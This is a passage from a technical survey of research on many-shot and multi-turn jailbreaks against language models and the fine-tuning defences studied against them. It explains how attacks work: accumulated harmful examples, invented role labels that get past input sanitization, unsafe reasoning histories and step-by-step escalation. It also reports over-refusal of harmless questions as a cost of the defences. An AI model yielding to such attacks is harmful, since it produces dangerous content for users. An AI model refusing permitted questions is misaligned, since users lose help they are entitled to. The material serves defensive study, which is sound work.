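Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, propose an explanation for why the intercept moves and the slope stays the same. They treat the model as if it starts with a prior probability for each behaviour the prompt might call for, then updates those probabilities on every example by Bayes' rule.

With two behaviours, complying ($+$) and refusing ($-$), the expected probability of another harmful answer after $n$ examples is

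$$p_n = \frac{(P^+)^{\kappa n+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{\kappa n+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{\kappa n}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{\kappa n}\rho^-}.$$

Here $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the priors, $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of the harmful answer under each behaviour, and $\kappa$ is the amount of updating that one example produces. The odds in favour of complying are

$$\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{\kappa n},$$

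so every example multiplies them by the same factor. As $n$ grows, $p_n$ approaches $P^+$, whatever the prior was.

Suppose each shot multiplies the odds of complying by 4, and the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. After 5 shots the odds are about even, since $4^5 = 1{,}024$. If safety training cuts the prior odds a thousandfold, to 1 in a million, the attacker needs 10 shots instead of 5 under this law. To change what the model can learn in context, training would have to alter $\kappa$ or the two likelihoods. For instance, it could make $P^+$ small, so that the model gives a harmful answer a low probability even when it has inferred with certainty that the prompt calls for one.

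Arora and colleagues fitted the law to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using a many-shot jailbreaking set built from HarmBench and three tests of undesirable personality traits. Instruction tuning had lowered the prior for the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the estimated probability that the prompt called for them rose to its maximum in both versions. Tuning again only postponed the failure, although this was ordinary instruction tuning of one model, not training on many-shot transcripts.

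The fitted parameters describe the model's outputs and may not correspond to anything inside it. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the average fitting error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. So Arora and colleagues don't claim that language models are Bayesian learners.

Arora and colleagues also experimented on small transformers trained from scratch on artificial sequences, with more encouraging results. Light fine-tuning towards one source of sequences mostly changed the prior. Heavier fine-tuning could stop examples from bringing the other sources back, but larger models needed more of it. So what a model can learn in context may not be fixed. Arora and colleagues suggest that Llama's instruction tuning may have been too small, relative to its pretraining, to have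 this effect.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that attack success still rises with the number of harmful examples in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. The paper found this pattern in all seven image-and-text models tested and explains it in the same Bayesian terms.

### A recipe with longer transcripts

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks, and the rest were ordinary text meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

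Each attack example placed question-and-answer pairs in which the assistant misbehaved before a target question. One source of pairs contained harmful questions with compliant answers, and its prompts ran from 8 to 49 shots. The other contained ordinary questions answered with insults, and its prompts ran from 8 to 65 shots. For every number of shots in these ranges, the researchers made 24 examples with different target questions. They then replaced the bad answer to each target question with a refusal or a polite reply.

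The usual supervised fine-tuning loss is applied only to this final "recovery" answer. The bad answers are in the context, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so it learns to break the pattern at the end.

Half of the attack examples used the model's real role markers, and half used invented labels for "user" and "assistant". The invented labels were included because of input sanitization, a common precaution in which the company hosting a model strips real role markers from user input. An attacker then has to imitate a dialogue with made-up labels. Anil and colleagues had found that relabelling the turns shifted the intercept but not the slope, so they expected little from this precaution.

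The harmless part of the training data consisted of everyday and scientific conversations of 1 to 40 exchanges, plus a small set of number-sequence puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery computed the loss on all the assistant's turns in these conversations. They updated all the model's weights in a single pass through the data, at a low learning rate.

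In one experiment, they also computed the loss on the fake assistant's bad answers, hoping to help the model recognise which text was its own. This flattened the slopes very well, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour. Adding vectors to the activations to mark text as the user's or the assistant's never reliably beat fine-tuning alone. Without training, these vectors were either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that they disrupted ordinary learning from examples.

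### Slopes and judged answers

The tests ran from 0 to 48 shots, with 100 attacks at each step. They used held-out items from the two training sources, Harmful1 and Insults, and two sets of harmful questions from other sources, Harmful2 and Harmful3. The slopes below are changes in the logarithm of the per-token NLL. They appear to be per doubling of the number of shots, which fits the reported intercepts and end points. The last column averages two judge models' ratings of the answers to the longest attacks that used real role markers (48 shots, or 28 for Harmful3).

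| Test set | Source in training? | Slope before, invented labels | Slope after, real markers | Slope after, invented labels | Appropriate answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | Yes | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 | 55% → 98% |
| Insults | Yes | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3.5% → 98.5% |
| Harmful2 | No | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 71% → 99% |
| Harmful3 | No | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 78.5% → 96% |

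On the three sets of harmful questions, the untuned model's slope was even steeper with real markers. Fine-tuning therefore did change the slope over the range tested, cutting it by more than half on Harmful1 and removing the decline on the other sets.

The intercepts moved much less than the slopes, which is close to the reverse of what Anil and colleagues found. With invented labels, the intercept for Harmful1 rose from 0.05 to 0.10, while the one for Insults stayed at 0.37.

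Invented labels were a weak attack on this model even before fine-tuning. When the examples used them, it already answered at least 99% of the harmful questions appropriately. Only its results on Insults could improve much, and training raised the share of appropriate answers there from between 27% and 46%, depending on the judge, to at least 98%. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a model of this size partly fails to recognise unfamiliar labels as a dialogue, in which case a stronger model would be more vulnerable.

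The slope on Harmful2 was positive, meaning that the harmful answer became slightly less likely as examples accumulated. If the model had merely learned to ignore the examples, the slope would be zero. The model may instead have learned to refuse after a long run of misbehaviour, as every attack example in the training data would have taught it to do. That would be useful, but limited to this kind of prompt.

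### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their flatter slopes to the invented labels in the training data. They write that without those examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. The varied formats may well have forced the model to recognize the pattern itself rather than one set of markers.

The two studies also differ in the number of shots they used, which may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 shots and tested up to 30, so much of their curve covers lengths the model never saw in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 shots and tested up to 48. A model that had learned to refuse at each length it saw in training would show a flat line across that whole range, and the line could still turn downwards at greater lengths. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore didn't run the stronger test,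 which is to use prompts longer than any in training.

The models and training mixtures also differ, so no single cause stands out. A small experiment could separate two of the possible causes. Training the same Llama model with invented labels but no more than 10 shots, then testing it at 48, would show whether variety in format is enough to flatten the slope beyond the trained lengths.

### How far the projection reaches

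On Harmful1 the slope remained negative, and Ackerman and Panickssery use it to estimate when the fine-tuned model would fail. They place the start of successful jailbreaks at an NLL of about 1.0 per token, where the logarithm is zero. The fine-tuned model's log NLL was 0.03 at 48 shots and fell by 0.011 per doubling, so the line reaches zero after

$$\frac{0.03}{0.011} \approx 2.7 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 48 \times 2^{2.7} \approx 310 \text{ shots}.$$

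Their own estimate is about $2^8$, or 256 shots. The published values are rounded to two or three decimals, so they are consistent with anything from roughly 230 to 440 shots.

They considered this safely out of reach because they thought the model's context window was 8,192 tokens and estimated that 256 shots would need about four times that. But the window is much longer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, gives a window of up to 128,000 tokens, and the copy of Meta's model card in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists the same length for the 8-billion-parameter version. The shorter figure matches the earlier Llama 3 8B. Gradient, a company that published a version of that model with an extended context, gives the original window as 8k.

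If 49 shots fill 8,192 tokens, each shot takes about 167 tokens, and 310 shots take about 52,000. The projected failure at 310 shots is therefore well within the real context window, which holds about 765 shots.

It is unclear whether the model would fail there, because the threshold of 1.0 is weakly supported. Ackerman and Panickssery based it partly on the untuned model's score of about 94% appropriate answers at 4 shots, which they took as a sign that jailbreaks had begun. But the same model scored about the same with no shots (95% and 92% from the two judges), so the examples had not yet had an effect.

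Other points on the curve suggest a lower threshold. With invented labels, the untuned model reached a log NLL of −0.06 at 48 shots and still answered appropriately 99% of the time. With real markers, it reached −0.11 and answered appropriately 55% of the time. If the fine-tuned model kept answering appropriately until its log NLL fell to −0.06, the same line predicts that it would fail at about 14,000 shots, far beyond the context window. At 765 shots, the line predicts a log NLL of only about −0.014. This comparison is rough, because a given NLL may not mean the same thing under different labels or after fine-tuning.

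On Harmful1, the study shows a flatter slope, but failure is only postponed, to somewhere between a few hundred and many thousands of shots. Testing the fine-tuned model at 300 to 750 shots would narrow that range, and prompts of that length fit in the real context window.

### What the training cost

After fine-tuning, the model refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, and its refusals of 200 harmful ones did not drop. It could still learn from examples. Given up to 64 examples of digit strings translated into the words "evens" and "odds", it was essentially as accurate as the untuned model.

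The average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference well within the noise. Results in longer conversations were more mixed. When the judges compared pairs of answers to ordinary chats, they preferred the untuned model by 53% to 22% in one case and 53% to 18% in the other, apparently because the fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists. On one of the two sets in which another harmful question followed a long run of refusals, they preferred the fine-tuned model's refusals by 67% to 15% and 70% to 11%. The fine-tuned model tailored its refusals to the request, while the untuned model gave a stock phrase.

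These tests don't show whether the model answers a harmless question after forty harmful exchanges. OR-Bench presents each question alone, and the digit task has no harmful content. The insult prompts come closest, since their questions are harmless, but the judges were told to decide only whether an answer went against a model's usual safety training, and a needless refusal would pass that check. A model that had learned to refuse everything after a run of bad behaviour could therefore do well on all of these tests.

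### When the examples include reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and some open ones accept a conversation history that includes the reasoning behind earlier replies. *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu, 2026) shows how much including this reasoning strengthens the attack. It compares histories in which the assistant's reasoning and answers both comply with harmful requests with histories that keep only the answers. The percentages below are the shares of GPT-oss-20B's final answers that a judge model rated unsafe.

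| History contains | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bad reasoning and bad answers | 2.25% | 42.00% | 78.75% |

GPT-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, seemed immune to many-shot examples that contained only answers. After 16 such examples, the judge rated 39.75% of its reasoning unsafe, but the model corrected itself before answering. Zhou and colleagues think that adding unsafe reasoning to the examples works because it prevents this correction, by showing the model how to follow unsafe reasoning through to the end.

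A service that hides reasoning or strips it from the history is less exposed to the attack, but anyone who runs an open model can write the history as they like. The same method can also make a model refuse more harmless questions. GPT-oss-20B refused 16.2% of a set of harmless questions asked alone, and 36.0% after 16 dialogues in which the assistant had reasoned its way to needless refusals.

Zhou and colleagues also used these dialogues to add a control missing from Chen and colleagues' drift plots, placing the same harmful history before both harmful and harmless requests. In GPT-oss-20B, histories that contained only answers moved the activations of both kinds of request in roughly the same direction, so the two stayed apart and the model kept refusing. Histories with bad reasoning brought them together. Drift alone therefore doesn't make a model comply, and the model's ability to distinguish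 harmful requests from harmless ones matters more.

### Training on bad reasoning

Zhou and colleagues' defence, ARCF, uses such histories as training data. They took 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse. Half of the prompts received a four-dialogue history that set the wrong example, and the other half had no history. With or without a history, the target answer was safe for a harmful prompt and helpful for a harmless one.

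ARCF changes only the data, so it works with different training methods. Zhou and colleagues combined it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each prompt several times (four here) and each answer's reward is compared with the others in its group. They trained three open reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series and attacked them with 16-shot histories, four times the length used in training. They did not train GPT-oss-20B, so its 78.75% has no "after" figure. The table gives the percentage of safe final answers.

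| Model | Original | SFT | SFT with ARCF | GRPO | GRPO with ARCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSLLaMA3-8B | 36.75 | 10.00 | 78.50 | 86.00 | 99.25 |
| DSQwen3-8B | 11.00 | 10.25 | 90.00 | 88.75 | 97.50 |
| DSQwen2-14B | 6.50 | 10.75 | 56.75 | 19.50 | 99.75 |

This is better evidence of resistance to stronger attacks than Ackerman and Panickssery's, since the attacks are longer than the training examples. Ordinary SFT on the same prompts gave almost no protection. GRPO alone protected the final answers of two models quite well, but their reasoning was still unsafe in over 86% of cases. Adding ARCF raised the share of safe reasoning from 13.5% to 92.5% in DSQwen3-8B, but only from 11.75% to 56.75% in DSLLaMA3-8B.

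Zhou and colleagues found that DSQwen3-8B reasoned more safely under the 16-shot attack when they trained it with GRPO on longer histories. Its reasoning was safe 23.75% of the time after training on two-dialogue histories, 92.5% with four dialogues and 93.25% with eight.

The harmless half of the data is essential. A version trained only on harmful prompts gave safe answers to every 16-shot attack, but it answered 21% to 39% of harmless questions when the history contained needless refusals. Models trained with both GRPO and ARCF answered 84% to 87% of these questions, compared with 29% to 62% for GRPO alone. These last figures may overstate the benefit, because the model that judged refusals in the test also supplied the refusal reward during training. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge mostly held steady. The longer prompts increased the compute needed for GRPO by about a fifth.

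### Attacks outside the training data

Zhou and colleagues also tested three kinds of attack that the training had not included, all without example dialogues. The numbers are percentages of safe final answers, averaged here over the three models.

| Attack | SFT | SFT with ARCF | GRPO | GRPO with ARCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS: adversarial prompts written by experts | 53.4 | 54.6 | 74.1 | 77.9 |
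| Prefill: the attacker supplies the start of the reply | 66.4 | 69.1 | 89.9 | 94.7 |
| H-CoT: misleading reasoning inside the request | 12.0 | 14.7 | 26.0 | 34.7 |

The gains are much smaller than those on the kind of attack used in training, and they are not uniform. Under GRPO, DSLLaMA3-8B became less safe with ARCF on two of the three tests, falling from 83.8% to 79.0% on FORTRESS and from 32% to 26% on H-CoT. H-CoT is the most informative case because it also relies on misleading reasoning and differs mainly in where it places it. If ARCF had taught the models to distrust bad reasoning in general, they should have done well on H-CoT, but even the best of them gave an unsafe answer 60% of the time. ARCF therefore mostly improves safety in the context it trains on, with a modest benefit elsewhere.

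The study can't show whether the slope changed. Zhou and colleagues tested the trained models with no examples and with 16, used different questions in each condition, and didn't fit a curve. A model with a slope of zero and a model that fails at 64 shots could both have produced these results.

Their measurements inside DSQwen2-14B hint that ARCF only postpones the failure. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to separate harmful from harmless requests asked alone, then applied it to requests preceded by harmful dialogues. In the original model, the classifiers at most layers misclassified nearly all the harmful requests as harmless. After ARCF, classifiers in many middle and later layers recognised more of them, but less reliably with 16 dialogues than with 4. Apparently, the training reduced the shift in how the model represents harmful requests, but the shift still depended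 on the number of examples.

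## Fine-tuning on multi-turn adversarial conversations

A developer can write a many-shot jailbreak in advance, because the whole attack fits in one prompt. In a multi-turn attack, each of the attacker's messages depends on the model's previous reply, so training data have to come from actual conversations. People can play the attacker, but they are slow, so most researchers use a language model instead.

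### How the conversations are made

In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present XGuard-Train, a set of 30,695 adversarial conversations averaging 5.1 turns. They started with 10,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak. For each request, one model wrote two to five plans for a conversation and another carried them out against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek V3. A judge model scored every reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the attack ended at the first 5. A model then read the conversation and the harmful answer and wrote a replacement for that answer, which had to explain why the last question was unsafe, refuse it, and fit naturally into the conversation.

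The replacement changes only the last reply. In one published example, the reply just before it had scored 4, so a mostly compliant answer can remain in the transcript. If the training loss covered every assistant turn, the model would learn to give such answers too. For many-shot prompts, Ackerman and Panickssery avoided this problem by computing the loss only on the final answer.

Other methods also attack the model, judge its replies and replace harmful ones. They differ in which reply they correct, whether they also use the harmful reply as an example of what to avoid, whether the attacker keeps learning, and how much harmless conversation they add to the training data.

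### SafeMTData and XGuard-Train

Rahman and colleagues compared 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train with SafeMTData, an earlier set of 1,680 conversations from the researchers who developed ActorAttack. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on an ordinary instruction set, Tulu-Mix, either alone or with one of the safety sets. They then attacked each version with ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful subject through related people and things, and with X-Teaming, in which several models plan a conversation, hold it and revise messages that fail. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

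| Training data | X-Teaming | ActorAttack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-Mix only | 80.5 | 44.0 | 62.3 |
| With SafeMTData | 49.1 | 8.9 | 29.0 |
| With XGuard-Train | 22.6 | 18.9 | 20.8 |

Each safety set gives the best protection against the attack it came from, so the averages of 29.0% and 20.8% each combine a familiar attack with an unfamiliar one. Against the unfamiliar attack, SafeMTData cut X-Teaming's success on Llama by 39%, and XGuard-Train cut ActorAttack's by 57%. XGuard-Train's larger reduction may come from its more varied plans, but it also supplied eight times as many conversations.

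When Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuning mostly protected the model against the attack in its training data, with almost no transfer to the other attack. SafeMTData left X-Teaming's success rate nearly unchanged, at 77.4% compared with 79.2% for Tulu-Mix alone. XGuard-Train nearly halved X-Teaming's success rate but reduced ActorAttack's only from 21.4% to 18.2%.

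The paper's results table also gives much higher figures for the two safety-trained Llama models than the text does. X-Teaming succeeds against them 93.7% and 52.2% of the time, which raises their averages to 51.3% and 35.6%. According to a footnote, these figures come from a larger attack, with 50 plans and up to ten turns. The lower figures presumably come from the standard attack, which uses ten plans and seven turns. If so, comparing the two sets shows how the models hold up against a stronger attack, and the XGuard-Train model did badly. Part of the increase comes from the extra attempts, since an attack counts as successful if any plan works, but a real attacker can make more attempts too.

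Multi-turn training did little to improve single-turn safety. On WildGuard's adversarial prompts, attack success against Llama was 25.8% with Tulu-Mix alone, 27.3% with SafeMTData and 23.7% with XGuard-Train. The corresponding rates for Qwen were 27.3%, 26.1% and 28.8%, so the ranking was reversed. On Jailbreak Trigger, a set of 13 single-turn attacks, XGuard-Train raised Llama's rate of harmful replies from 10% to 18% but made Qwen slightly safer. Most scores for general ability did not fall much, although Qwen's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems dropped from 70% to 33% with SafeMTData and to 63% with XGuard-Train.

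### Correcting replies before the last one

A conversation may move toward a harmful answer for several turns before the model gives it. In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) try to find the earlier replies that led to the harmful answer. Their attacker explores a tree of possible conversations, in which each branch is a different next move. After each turn, they ask the model the original harmful question and check whether it answers. Because the question stays the same while the conversation before it changes, this attack is a context shift in the strict sense, unlike most multi-turn attacks.

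For each turn in the tree, the search counts how many simulated conversations passed through it ($N$) and how many of those ended in a successful jailbreak ($Q$). A turn is high-risk if $Q/N$ exceeds a threshold. The defence, MUSE-D, collects the model's replies at high-risk turns and at the end of successful attacks. The model rewrites each reply more safely, and the two versions form a preference pair for DPO.

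Yan and colleagues compared this with ordinary DPO on requests from HarmBench. They used three attacks: their own tree search, ActorAttack, and Chain of Attack, which moves step by step from harmless questions to related harmful ones. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Attack | Untrained | DPO | MUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Tree search | 36.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
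| | ActorAttack | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| | Chain of Attack | 11.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tree search | 78.5 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| | ActorAttack | 57.0 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
| | Chain of Attack | 39.0 | 20.0 | 16.5 |

The paper marks Llama-3-8B as in-distribution and Qwen as out-of-distribution, apparently because the training conversations came from attacks on Llama. DPO alone accounts for most of Llama's improvement. On Qwen, the high-risk turns helped a lot against ActorAttack but only a little against the other attacks, and the tree-search attack still succeeded almost half the time. Conversations that succeed against one model may not expose another's weaknesses.

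To measure how often earlier turns matter, He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, removed one earlier exchange at a time from successful attacks and had the target model answer the final message again. The answer became safe in 47.1% of cases. In failed attacks, removing an exchange made the answer harmful only 5.9% of the time. The 47.1% figure probably overstates how many turns were necessary, because the model samples a new answer each time and some answers would have changed even with the whole conversation in place.

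He and colleagues developed this test mainly to train a better attacker, by giving more of the reward to the turns that contributed. They also use the turn-level credit to train a defender to react earlier, and report a better balance between safety and usefulness. The removal test shows why early supervision needs care. If about half of the earlier turns in a successful attack are redundant, correcting all of them will often teach the model to be cautious where caution makes no difference.

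### An attacker that keeps learning

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the attacker and the target together for three rounds, instead of using a fixed dataset of attacks that worked on an earlier model. In each round, the current attacker and target discuss 600 harmful goals in conversations of up to five turns, and the data also include 1,000 harmless prompts. Both models then train on the results.

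To decide how good a reply was, the researchers look at where the conversation went afterwards. At a harmful turn they take two candidate replies, $r$ and $r'$, continue the conversation from each, and score the two endings with a reward model that weighs safety and helpfulness. Let $s$ be the conversation so far, and let $R$ and $R'$ be the two final scores. The loss is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r'\mid s)}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2,$$

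where $\eta$ sets how far the model may move from its previous version. DPO needs to know only which reply is better, whereas this loss also uses how much better. Suppose the conversation ends with a score of 0.9 after $r$ and 0.2 after $r'$, and $\eta$ is 1. The loss reaches zero when the difference in brackets is 0.7, which means that the odds of $r$ over $r'$ have risen by a factor of $e^{0.7}$, or about 2.

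The targets were Zephyr-7B and Llama-2-7B, both from 2023. The final attacker succeeded against Zephyr 74.5% of the time before training, and 42.5%, 30.5% and 23.5% of the time after the first, second and third rounds. Two attacks not used in training also became much less effective. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and that of RedQueen, which hides a harmful purpose behind an invented scenario, fell from 57.5% to 19.5%. The rate of harmful replies to single-turn BeaverTails prompts fell from 24.5% to 11.5%. These results are better evidence of transfer than the Qwen results for XGuard-Train, although all the test attacks are automated conversations of a similar kind.

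It is harder to say how much of this came from the attacker's learning. In their ablations, Guo and colleagues varied the attacker's reasoning, the target's loss function, the number of turns and the attacker's base model, but they didn't freeze the attacker while the target kept training. Three rounds against a fixed attacker might have done nearly as well. The final test also isn't fully adaptive. Both models update at the end of each round, so the final attacker had trained against the target's previous version but not the finished one.

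The attacker also weakened in long conversations. Its harmfulness score peaked at turn 3 and had fallen by more than a third by turn 8. Resisting it therefore doesn't show that a model would keep refusing for 30 turns. The researchers acknowledge that the hand-written templates the attacker started from still limit it.

The method's drawbacks appear modest, but the paper reports two of them inconsistently. In one table, Zephyr's XSTest score improves from 0.283 to 0.231, while the text reports a 5.62% rise in over-refusal from a separate figure. The method also processes 2,158 tokens, compared with 1,792 for training on the last turn alone. This is a 20% increase, but the paper gives 17%, apparently because it divides by the larger number.

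### Circuit breakers and X-Boundary

The methods so far train the model's replies. A circuit breaker instead acts on the activations that lead to harmful output and scrambles them, so that the model can't continue with a harmful answer. The training data include harmful questions with their harmful answers. Let $\mathbf{h}_0(x)$ be the activation that the original model produces for a text $x$, and $\mathbf{h}_\theta(x)$ the activation of the model in training. For a harmful text, the loss is

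$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathbf{h}_\theta(x), \mathbf{h}_0(x))\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The loss is 1 while the activation still points in its original direction and 0 once it is at right angles to it. An activation of $(3, 4)$, for example, could become $(4, -3)$. For harmless text, a second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert\mathbf{h}_\theta(x) - \mathbf{h}_0(x)\rVert_2$, keeps the activation where it was.

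In principle, circuit breakers should help with context shifts, because a harmful answer has much the same content however the conversation reached it, so they could work without detecting the attack. In practice, circuit breakers trained on single exchanges have proved weak against multi-turn attacks. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore added harmful conversations based on SafeMTData to the training.

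This stopped most of the attacks but caused a lot of over-refusal. The researchers attribute the problem to questions such as "What are the harmful effects of meth on the human body?", whose activations lie close to harmful ones and get scrambled with them. Their method, X-Boundary, adds a third term to keep the two apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathbf{h}_\theta(x_{\text{refusal}}), \mathbf{h}_0(x_{\text{borderline}}))\big).$$

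Here $x_{\text{refusal}}$ is a refusal of a harmful request and $x_{\text{borderline}}$ is a sensitive but harmless question with a helpful answer. The term pushes refusals away from borderline answers because most of the scrambled harmful activations end up near those of refusals. The weights on the three terms change during training, shifting the emphasis from erasing and separating to preserving harmless behaviour.

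Lu and colleagues tested the method against ActorAttack, RedQueen and Crescendo, and measured over-refusal on four sets of harmless questions. Each cell below gives the average attack success rate, then the average over-refusal rate, both in percent.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 / 9.4 | 59.2 / 8.2 | 53.2 / 12.1 |
| SFT | 9.3 / 37.2 | 15.0 / 46.7 | 25.8 / 45.9 |
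| DPO | 12.2 / 26.7 | 24.7 / 22.8 | 30.5 / 30.5 |
| Circuit breaker | 9.0 / 34.8 | 11.0 / 31.1 | 12.8 / 45.6 |
| X-Boundary | 9.2 / 14.8 | 13.7 / 11.9 | 14.5 / 19.8 |

X-Boundary stopped nearly as many attacks as the ordinary circuit breaker and caused less than half as much over-refusal. It also protected against attacks other than the one used to create SafeMTData. On Llama, RedQueen's success rate fell from 25% to 1% and Crescendo's from 34% to 10%. Models trained with X-Boundary scored about the same as before in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, whereas SFT lowered coding scores by four to seven percentage points.

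### Making the model state a decision first

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to state its safety decision before every reply. The model first writes a line about what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then writes either COMPLY or REFUSE on the next line, and then answers. The idea comes from earlier work showing that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a conversation that makes a compliant opening seem natural can undo the refusal. The decision line puts an explicit choice near the start of the reply, where the refusal is vulnerable.

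This format makes the reward for reinforcement learning simple. The researchers know in advance which conversations grew from harmful requests, so a rule can check the model's decisions without a judge model. The model gets a reward of 1 if its last decision is right and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. Without the reply requirement, it could have gotten the reward by writing REFUSE and stopping. The researchers also had to cap the length of each reply, because the model had learned to write such long answers to the easy early turns that it ran out of space before the hard ones.

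The decision line was essential. A version that assessed the user's intent but stated no decision did worse on human-written attacks than the untrained model. Forcing the untrained model to write REFUSE made all its replies safe, while forcing it to write COMPLY led to many harmful ones. The trained models were much safer even when forced to write COMPLY, so training had changed their replies as well as their decisions.

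Ma and colleagues also tried spreading the final reward evenly over all the turns, which lowered both safety and over-refusal. This result is compatible with Guo and colleagues' claim that training only on the last turn makes safety generalize less well, because they score each reply by what followed from it. An evenly spread reward also credits turns that had no effect on the outcome, a flaw that He and colleagues also found in training attackers. So correcting earlier replies can still be worthwhile if the method can identify which ones affected the outcome.

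### The same conversations, different methods

Comparisons between these studies are unreliable because each uses its own data, models and attacks. Ma and colleagues therefore trained several earlier methods on their own set of conversations, which came from five kinds of automated attack. The table gives the average percentage of safe replies over five multi-turn test sets, the percentage of safe replies on MHJ (a collection of jailbreaks written by people), and the percentage of harmless XSTest questions refused.

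| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: safe | MHJ | XSTest refusals | Qwen3-8B: safe | MHJ | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 |
| SFT | 75.9 | 55.1 | 14.0 | 59.9 | 35.6 | 17.6 |
| DPO | 69.4 | 46.7 | 10.4 | 80.2 | 53.6 | 26.0 |
| MTSA | 69.2 | 47.1 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 70.9 | 38.4 |
| MUSE-D | 67.2 | 45.3 | 8.4 | 85.7 | 61.5 | 20.4 |
| X-Boundary | 86.3 | 52.0 | 16.8 | 64.6 | 27.4 | 18.8 |
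| ShallowDefend, rule | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 |
| ShallowDefend, judge | 92.9 | 71.1 | 21.6 | 87.6 | 63.1 | 16.8 |

The last row shows a version in which a judge model supplies the reward and the model can also redirect the user safely.

Neither SFT nor preference training is better in general. SFT gave safer results on Llama, and DPO did on Qwen. In all five comparisons, including those on Lu and colleagues' three models, the safer method also refused more XSTest questions. This suggests that the choice of method mostly affects how cautious the model becomes, not how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

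The more elaborate forms of preference training also show no consistent advantage. MTSA and MUSE-D did no better than DPO on Llama but somewhat better on Qwen, where the MTSA-trained model refused 38.4% of the harmless questions. Ma and colleagues used fixed conversations for every method, so their comparison does not test MTSA's learning attacker. X-Boundary was very effective on Llama, but on Qwen it barely improved on the untrained model against human-written attacks. It also led both models to refuse slightly more harmless questions than SFT, unlike in its own paper.

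Some of these differences may come from hyperparameter tuning. DPO, MTSA, MUSE-D and X-Boundary had no measurable effect on Qwen until Ma and colleagues changed their published settings. DPO needed a higher learning rate and eight passes through the data. The scores also depend on the judge. On conversations based on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, one judge rated 54.5% of the untrained Llama's replies safe and another rated 91.6%. ShallowDefend came first or nearly first under most judges, but on MHJ its lead over MTSA for Qwen is within the margin of error.

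The test sets also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. On the two that use the same kinds of attack as the training but different harmful requests, the rule-based ShallowDefend gave safe replies at least 97% of the time with both models. On MultiBreak, an automated set absent from training, it raised Qwen's share of safe replies from 23.8% to 97.6%, which is strong evidence of transfer. It did worst on the human-written attacks, where 24.8% of Qwen's replies and 41.5% of Llama's were still unsafe.

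### How much harmless conversation to include

If every long conversation in the training data ends in a refusal, a model can learn to refuse because the conversation is long. Ma and colleagues guard against this by adding an equal number of harmless conversations, matched to the harmful ones in length and style. Guo and colleagues use five harmless prompts for every three harmful goals. Rahman and colleagues describe combining Tulu-Mix with the safety data in a 1:2 ratio. If the numbers follow that order, they used twice as much safety data as ordinary data.

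Ma and colleagues also varied the ratio of harmful to harmless conversations. A larger share of harmful conversations made the model more resistant to human-written attacks, but made over-refusal and answer quality much worse. A larger share of harmless ones reduced over-refusal only slightly. Scores on the other automated tests were close to the maximum at every ratio, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen no benefit from including more harmful data.

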